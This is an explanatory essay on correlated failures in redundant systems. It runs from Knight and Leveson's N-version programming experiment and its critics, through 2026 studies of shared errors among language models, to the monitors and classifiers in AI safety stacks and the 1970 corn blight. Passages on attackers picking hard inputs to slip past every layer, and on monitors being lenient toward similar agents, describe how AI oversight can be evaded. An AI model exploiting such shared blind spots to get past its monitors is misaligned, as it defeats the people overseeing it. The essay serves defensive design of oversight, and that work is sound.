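Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program to the same specification. The program takes up to 100 points from a simulated radar, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

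The students could consult books but not each other. An earlier experiment with the same problem had revealed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove them. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Every program got a different set, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of real use.

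Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have coincided on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and chance can't explain a gap that large.

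| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. The shared faults they describe are in geometry and arithmetic. For example, the program has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers have limited precision.

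The programs with the cosine fault each failed between 71 and 206 times, but this fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Many of the shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. An auditor who compared two AI monitors only by reading their designs could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often they fail together.

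Programmers made some of the same mistakes even when they worked at different universities or had more experience. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

Still, a second program would have prevented 98% of the failures. The relevant measure for comparison with a safety stack is how often two programs both fail. Based on the table, an average pair would have failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the pair would have failed together on about 0.4 inputs in a million, so joint failures were about 36 times as frequent as independence predicts.

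### The critics and the 1990 reply

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this program, and that engineers should not rely on independence in life-critical systems without more evidence. Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

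Critics mainly objected that students working casually on a class project hadn't really done N-version programming, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's own published method. Their programs also failed far less often than those in the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. They failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen unusually difficult inputs.

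The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were too few. The students had done their own testing beforehand, and a separate study by Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind shared failures. This makes sense if testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as lost whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and the system could have noticed the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Joseph's objection has some force for railway signals, which can safely turn red when the versions disagree. But it doesn't apply to two safety classifiers that can only allow or block a request, because if both are wrong about the same request, they must have given the same answer.

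Finally, the critics cited a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams using six programming languages produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the study counted faults in the code, not failures on the same input, so it did not test independence. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

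The strongest part of the reply is a second experiment, led by a NASA researcher with Kelly's participation. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs, and their failures were not independent either. The programs studied in the group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, were developed through a process much closer to the one the critics recommended. Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

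All these experiments used students and small programs. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but Knight and Leveson suspected that students' mistakes are more random. If so, professionals' failures would overlap more.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985) that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

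Imagine a very large number of teams writing the same program. Let t(x) be the share of their programs that fail on input x, so that t(x) measures how difficult x is. Now pick two programs at random. The teams worked separately, so for any particular x the chance that both programs fail is t(x) × t(x). To get the chance that both fail on a random input, average this over all inputs:

P(both fail) = mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t

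The second step follows from the definition of variance. The first term, (mean of t)², is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so two programs will almost always fail together more often than independent programs would.

For example, suppose t is 0.1 on 1% of inputs, the difficult ones, and 0 on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But both fail on 1% of the difficult inputs, so they actually fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. If one program fails, the input must be a difficult one, so the chance that the other also fails is 10% rather than 0.1%.

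As with the layers of a safety stack, improving each program doesn't remove the overlap in their failures. If every team improves its program until it has a 1% chance of failing on each difficult input, two programs still fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, because that ratio depends only on the share of inputs where failures are concentrated.

In this model, programs may not fail independently even though the teams that write them share no code, supplier or training. The variance of t corresponds to the extra overlap in the formula for two layers.

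Attackers can cause failures more often than ordinary users because they don't choose inputs at random. In the example, someone who sends only difficult inputs gets past one program 10% of the time and past both 1% of the time, 100 times as often as a test on ordinary traffic would show.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or different kinds of testing. An input that is difficult with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own t:

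P(both fail) = (mean of t_A) × (mean of t_B) + covariance of t_A and t_B

Unlike the variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Continuing the example, suppose each method has its own 1% of difficult inputs, on which it fails 10% of the time. The result depends on how many of these inputs the methods have in common:

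| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Both fail, per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| Half | 50 |
| One in ten | 10 |
| One in a hundred (independence) | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Any reduction in the overlap helps in proportion, so different methods are worth having even if they are far from independent. Full independence would require 99% of the inputs that are difficult for one method to be easy for the other.

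In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report a positive covariance in Knight and Leveson's data. They report a negative covariance in another experiment, but call that case rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, because managers seldom know which inputs a method makes difficult.

Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide several programs among different methods when only one program has to be correct. If the methods are equally good and equally different from one another, the best split uses all of them as evenly as possible. With five programs and three methods, two, two and one is better than three, one and one. This applies to safety stacks in which any layer can block a request, but not always to majority votes, where mixing methods can make failures more common.

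In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the same mathematics to one AI that writes code and another that checks it. Ghanem proposes measuring their independence by dividing the share of the writer's own flaws that the checker misses by the share it misses of flaws planted by someone else. If the checker misses 30% of the writer's flaws but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem argues that such measurements are necessary because engineering standards define independence as having separate staff, management and money, and two companies can meet that definition while licensing the same model. An AI auditor could run a similar test on a developer's agents and the monitor that watches them.

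### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

N-version programming never became common, partly because separate teams of programmers are expensive. AI models can now write the extra versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents built on 23 models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each agent wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests.

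On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The excess looks smaller than in 1986 mainly because one program failed 10,469 times, which raises the expected number. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 3.

Most of the failing programs had the same fault. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circle through all three points can be much larger.

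Changing the programming language did little to prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different company's agent didn't reliably help either.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. If every program had failed at the average rate, independently of the others, it would have fallen to about 0.45. (Taking the programs' different failure rates into account makes it about 0.3.)

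Most of this improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which accounts for 218 of the 387. The other programs account for 169, not much more than the 131 that remained after voting. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, most of them apparently on the same 419 inputs, and any two that fail together will outvote the third program in a group of three. Voting protects well against a mistake that only one program makes, but poorly against a mistake that more than a third of them make.

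Ron and colleagues also found that 11,844 of the groups, or 68%, never failed. This is partly because 56% of the single programs never failed either. In 10,296 of the groups, at least two of the three programs never failed, so the majority vote was always correct. Of the remaining 7,000 groups, only 22% never failed.

A single specification with an awkward piece of geometry might be unrepresentative. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, with twelve models writing in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then counted a program or group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

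This was 43–44% of the improvement that independence would have brought. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share was only 27% for groups of three and 24% for groups of five. Different languages helped a little and different prompts hardly at all. One pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% and 69%. A developer that wants a second layer to fail differently should therefore change the model before it changes the prompt, and should test several models, because some pairs overlap much less than others.

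The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Some differences between programs were also superficial. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake. Two monitors that miss different examples in a test might likewise share a weakness that a slightly different attack would expose.

Most of the twelve models were small or fairly old by late 2026, and the failures of newer models may overlap more or less than theirs did. In this study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less than the weaker models' did.

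### Several programs or one better one

Les Hatton argued in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997) that several versions are more reliable than a single good one, and cheaper in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. The experiments support the claim about reliability, at least when the single version is of average quality. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%. A developer with one average program would have to eliminate about 94% of its failures to match that.

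Testing alone may not achieve that. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault is harder to find, and fixing it prevents fewer failures. In a study of IBM software, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. At some point, writing a second program may be cheaper than further work on the first.

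Lui Sha made the opposite case in 2001. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), he found that for a team with a fixed budget, one program is almost always better than three that vote. Some single programs also did very well in the coding experiments of 2026. No combination in Nogueira and colleagues' study was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the eleven admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed, so a vote could not have improved on any of them.

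Knowing which program to pick is difficult. All 48 programs had passed the same 200 tests, including the one that later failed 10,469 times. Voting helps most when someone can't tell the good programs from the bad ones, and a developer is in roughly that position when judging monitors against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the case for one good version is strongest if a manager can freely move money and people between versions, and weakest if the versions already exist or if each is already as good as its makers can get it. For an AI developer, a second monitor is easier to justify if another company has already built it, because adding it doesn't take researchers away from the first.

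Aircraft makers have also disagreed. Airbus uses separately written programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for its 777 because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted their communication with the engineers who design the whole system, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies use more than one kind of processor in their redundant flight computers. Up to 2001, no one had reported a catastrophe caused by a software design fault in any system with separately written programs, but single programs for such systems are also very reliable, so this doesn't show how much the diversity contributed.

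Regulators want catastrophic failures of flight controls to happen less than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at that level. Airbus's certification did not rely on its use of different programs. The industry's guidelines let a company substitute diversity for some other safety practices only if it demonstrates the specific benefit. AI auditors could apply the same rule by asking a developer how often its two oversight layers miss the same attack before crediting the second.

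## Whether different AI models make different mistakes

A developer can add a second oversight layer fairly cheaply by building it on another company's model. The second layer adds protection only if its model makes mistakes on different requests from the first layer's model. In the coding experiments of 2026, combining programs from different AI models brought less than half the improvement that would be expected if their errors were independent. Most of the other evidence comes from exam questions and marking tasks, which are a rough guide to how monitors fail but cover hundreds of models.

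### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | If they picked among the wrong answers at random |
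|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed on a wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on HELM. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added about 8 points, and models of similar size also shared more wrong answers. Even after allowing for these factors, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake. So a developer that picks its monitor from the best models on the market, even a rival's, is choosing from the group whose mistakes are most alike.

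Using models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that the models are different. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

They also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

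The leaderboard figures cover only questions that both models get wrong, so they don't show how often both models are wrong on the same question. That rate is the relevant one for safety classifiers, because they can only allow or block a request, so two classifiers that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

### Allowing for accuracy

Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two good models will agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

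CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if each spread its wrong answers evenly over the other options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. Unrelated models would both be right 49% of the time and share a wrong answer 3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 52%. If the two models agree on 76% of questions, they score 0.5. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, the expected agreement is 81%, so they would have to agree on about 91% of questions to get the same score. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives each option, so that a 51 to 49 split between two answers doesn't count as a firm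 choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models to hard exam questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher marks and also resemble the judges more. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model from Meta as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

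A monitor that resembles the agent it watches might be lenient toward it in the same way, though marking exam answers is quite different from spotting sabotage. Weak-to-strong training also helped less when the models were similar. The stronger model gained more on tasks where it and its weaker supervisor had initially made different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a second layer from another leading developer will catch a smaller share of the first layer's misses with each generation of models. The trend may not hold for every task, since the stronger models' failures overlapped less than the weaker models' in Nogueira and colleagues' coding study.

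### How many votes a panel is worth

Companies often ask several models to judge the same thing and take a majority vote. If the models' errors overlap, the panel is only as informative as a smaller number of independent judges, which a formula from survey statistics can estimate.

The average of k independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k. If every pair of votes instead has correlation φ, the variance of the average is

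(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The effective number of votes, n, is the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much. Setting σ²/n equal to the expression above gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With no correlation, n equals k, and with perfect correlation it equals 1. However many judges a company adds, n can never exceed 1/φ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which acted as judges on three tests. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise n above about 2.6.

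| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel's accuracy if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

On two of the three tests, a company would have done better using only the best judge, provided it knew which one that was. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, they were wrong about 9% of the time. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when they had access to the correct answers.

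These tests are harsh on the judges, because a third of the questions were those people disagreed on most, and a judge that sided with a large minority counted as wrong. People share mistakes on such questions too. Kohli estimates that human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

A much larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the same three tests to 32 models and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes from the same formula. But that formula records only whether each judge was right, and the answer changes with the question:

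- **How well does the panel reproduce the spread of human opinion?** It does so about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.
- **How varied are the judges' departures from human opinion?** They are about as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people.

The judges therefore differ, but much of that difference doesn't make the panel more accurate. Li and colleagues also had 32 models label online comments as toxic or not, which is closer to what a safety classifier does. That panel was worth only 1.7 votes.

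### When every model fails at once

Effective votes apply to averages and majority votes. In a safety stack where any layer can block a request, a harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it. Correlations between pairs of layers don't determine how often that happens.

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and each pair misses 1% together, as it would if their mistakes were independent. If the mistakes of all three were independent, they would together miss 0.1%. But the same pairwise figures could occur if no request got past all three, or if every request that got past two also got past the third, in which case all three would miss 1%. Testing the layers only in pairs would not distinguish these cases.

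Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and measured it on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail a problem.

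Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share, because a large enough group is likely to include a model that guesses right. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the usual answer options, every model got the same 12.7% wrong.

In a smaller group of 15 models, errors overlapped only slightly less between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. On a mix of tests, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 for the same provider and 0.46 for different providers. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38, respectively.

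### Hard questions or similar models

All of these results compare real models with hypothetical unrelated ones, so they depend on what "unrelated" means. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), the strongest challenge to them, argues that the 2025 studies adjust for how good the models are but not for how hard the questions are. Hard questions produce shared failures even among models with nothing in common, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of separately written programs. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan on the hiring theorem.

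Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. Both are always right on the easy half of the questions, and each is right 60% of the time on the other half, independently of the other model. Both are wrong on 8% of all questions. An analyst who looked only at their accuracy would expect 4% and conclude that the models were suspiciously alike.

Jo and colleagues use a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

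Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Treating all questions as equally hard made models on both leaderboards seem strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. Most of the correlation disappeared when difficulty was allowed to vary, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

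However, the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the study misses a question, the method classes it as hard, even if they all missed it because of the same gap in their training. It can therefore fail to detect that a group of models is uniform. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models seemed almost unrelated. The correlation between them appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 nearly identical programs for predicting people's incomes.

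Jo and colleagues also proved that a complicated enough set of hidden properties of the questions can explain any pattern of agreement between models. Statistics alone therefore can't settle the dispute, and an analyst has to decide beforehand what counts as an innocent reason for agreement. On the HELM data, they can't tell whether the models are independent or too similar for the method to work. On the Hugging Face data, they conclude that some monoculture exists, because the models form two groups that roughly match who built them but don't match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

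Other researchers found a smaller role for difficulty. Goel and colleagues saw only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, and this explained 7% of the panel's lost accuracy on MNLI. A finer scale explained more, but never much over a third on any test. The findings differ partly because the researchers define difficulty differently. If people find a question easy but all the models miss it, Jo and colleagues count it as a hard question, while Kohli counts it as a shared mistake. Kohli's definition is more useful to a developer deciding whether to add a human reviewer, because a person could catch that mistake.

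*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Even unrelated models would show some correlation, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The figures for people come from earlier work on other questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

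### Why the cause matters for the remedy

The reason two classifiers make the same mistakes doesn't change how many dangerous requests get through today. If each misses 10% of dangerous requests, and half of those misses are the same requests, then 5% get past both, whether the classifiers share a blind spot or those requests would fool any model.

The cause of a shared mistake affects how the developer should respond. If both classifiers have the same gap because they were trained on the same data, replacing one with a model trained on different data may close it. If the requests would fool any model that sees only the text, adding a third such model won't help much. The developer then needs a layer that sees other information, such as the account's history, or a control that doesn't depend on recognising the request. For instance, when the graduate student's AI agent orders materials for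 a flu experiment, the supplier could check who is buying them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that changing supplier can do little to reduce the errors models share. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from the models' separate error rates. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn far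 more by measuring how often a particular pair fails together than by checking that the two models come from different companies.

Checking whether two models make the same mistakes normally takes a set of cases with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without one, by asking about opposites. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong once. If two models both do this, they share an error. The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, and models trained to be consistent make most of their mistakes this way.

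### Results for safeguards and monitors

Few researchers have measured the overlap between safeguards themselves, and their results are mixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that no pair of safeguards in a seven-layer stack was measurably more diverse than two repeats of the same test. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that models trained on the outputs of a common "teacher" share more weaknesses than the models they came from. But *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* reports that the best group of three varied monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor did. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, tested four models as operators of a simulated control room and found that they failed at similar rates but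 mostly on different occasions.

Many of the models in this research are out of date. Kim and colleagues' leaderboards include models such as Llama 3.1, and Goel and colleagues' judges came from the same period. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The varied monitors all ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and the seven-layer stack protected Vicuna and Llama 2, which date from 2023. Chen's set of models is the most recent, but the leading developers have since replaced the best of them.

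Newer models make fewer mistakes, which could reduce joint failures even if the remaining mistakes are more alike. Suppose two older classifiers each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. Then 4.6% of dangerous requests get past both, so the second classifier stops more than half of what the first one misses. If two newer classifiers each miss 2%, with a correlation of 0.7, only 1.4% get past both, but the second stops less than a third of what the first misses. There is therefore less reason to pay for a second layer of the same kind, although the newer pair is safer overall.

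### Choosing and training for different mistakes

A developer can at least choose models that differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to detect such differences without test answers. They gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and ran pairs of replies through a file-compression program. If two replies compress much better together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. They then subtracted the part of the result due only to the replies' length and choice of characters.

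The more two models differed on this measure, the less often they gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the link was modest. Differences in what the replies meant did not improve the prediction. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

Li and colleagues tried every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges, and the panel of the most accurate judges was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members could make its errors 25% to 56% more varied, on the measure that compares them with people's errors, and also raise its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked in the top six individually, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower. This supports the argument that a less accurate tool can be the better addition, although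 the gain in accuracy was small.

Training models to err differently is harder. Goel and colleagues say that making a model less similar to others without harming its abilities is an open problem. Theory has advanced a little further. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate classifiers that rarely all fail on the same case.

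If each classifier had its own dataset, their failures would be independent. Suppose a newly trained classifier has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular case. Three classifiers trained on three separate datasets would all misjudge it 0.8% of the time. With one shared dataset, the result depends on where the mistakes come from:

- **Chance in the training process.** Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights. If these cause the mistakes, three training runs on the same data will all fail only 0.8% of the time.
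- **Chance in the data.** If 20% of possible datasets would mislead every run, all three classifiers fail together 20% of the time, and repeating the training achieves nothing.

Cohen and colleagues show that repeated training works well for "replicable" methods, which very probably produce the same classifier from two different datasets if their random choices stay the same. The mistakes therefore come mainly from the random choices, so a developer can still get diversity by changing those choices.

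Developers that pool their safety data could also reduce shared failures by each leaving out a different part of it when they train, though each classifier would be somewhat less accurate. When some rule of the kind being learned fits the data perfectly, two classifiers trained on separate halves can be guaranteed to fail together less often than a single classifier trained on all the data might fail in the worst case.

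Neither method helps with cases that are missing from the data. If one case in 1,000 is of a rare kind, a dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none, and every classifier trained on it may fail on that kind. With 5,000 cases the chance falls to 0.7%, and with 7,000 to 0.09%. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid the need for more data in situations like this.

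These results are for simple yes-or-no classifiers, not language models, but the problem of missing cases seems likely to carry over. If a shared incident database contains no example of some new kind of attack, ten companies could each train a classifier on it and all ten might miss that attack. A company that had also collected examples from its own testers would have some chance of catching it.

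## What uniform crops lost and gained

In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop because nearly all the plants had one component in common. Computer security researchers later took up the idea that such a monoculture is risky, and people debating AI safety tools now use it too.

### The component that corn hybrids shared

Hybrid corn comes from a cross between two inbred lines. Every corn plant has both a tassel, which makes pollen, and ears, which receive it, so seed companies have to stop the plants they use as mothers from pollinating themselves. They used to pay workers to pull off the tassels by hand, but by the 1960s they had a cheaper method. A type of corn found in Texas made no working pollen because of a gene in its cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Plants inherit their cytoplasm from the mother, so breeders could put "Texas cytoplasm" into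 almost any line and keep the rest of that line's genes.

Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 had Texas cytoplasm. Farmers could still choose among many hybrids from competing companies. In the spring of 1970, the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that these hybrids were genetically varied, because they came from many different inbred lines, but that their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform" (quoted in Shike, *When the Corn Died*). A farmer who planted three hybrids from three companies to spread the risk probably still had the same cytoplasm in all of them.

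Southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until a new strain of the fungus, race T, appeared. Race T makes a poison, T-toxin, that the older strain does not. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* describes how one gene in Texas cytoplasm makes plants both unable to produce pollen, which was the labour-saving trait, and susceptible to the toxin. The gene's protein sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. When the toxin binds to the protein, the protein forms pores in the membrane and the cell dies, as *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* summarises.

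In *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, Haridas, González and colleagues (2023) found the toxin genes arranged the same way in race T samples from widely separated places. This suggests that race T arose only once, and so that a single genetic accident in one fungus was enough to endanger most of the crop.

The blight appeared in Florida in February 1970 and had reached Minnesota and Canada by late August. Bauer puts the harvest about 700 million bushels below a forecast of 4.8 billion, partly because of drought. *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a chapter from a 1985 book, gives a loss of over a billion bushels, worth about $1 billion at the time. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, while dry weather protected much of the western Corn Belt. In wetter weather, the same uniformity could have led to losses far above 15%.

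The National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) was the official scientific response. In a passage that Doyle quotes, it concluded that American corn plants had become, in one sense, "as alike as identical twins". A later Council chapter, *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, makes the more precise point that uniformity does not by itself make a crop vulnerable, and that a varied crop can still be vulnerable if all its plants share one susceptible trait. The American chestnut was genetically varied, but a single fungus virtually destroyed it. Counting the differences between two safety stacks could mislead in the same way, since an attacker needs only a weakness they share.

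### The warnings before 1970

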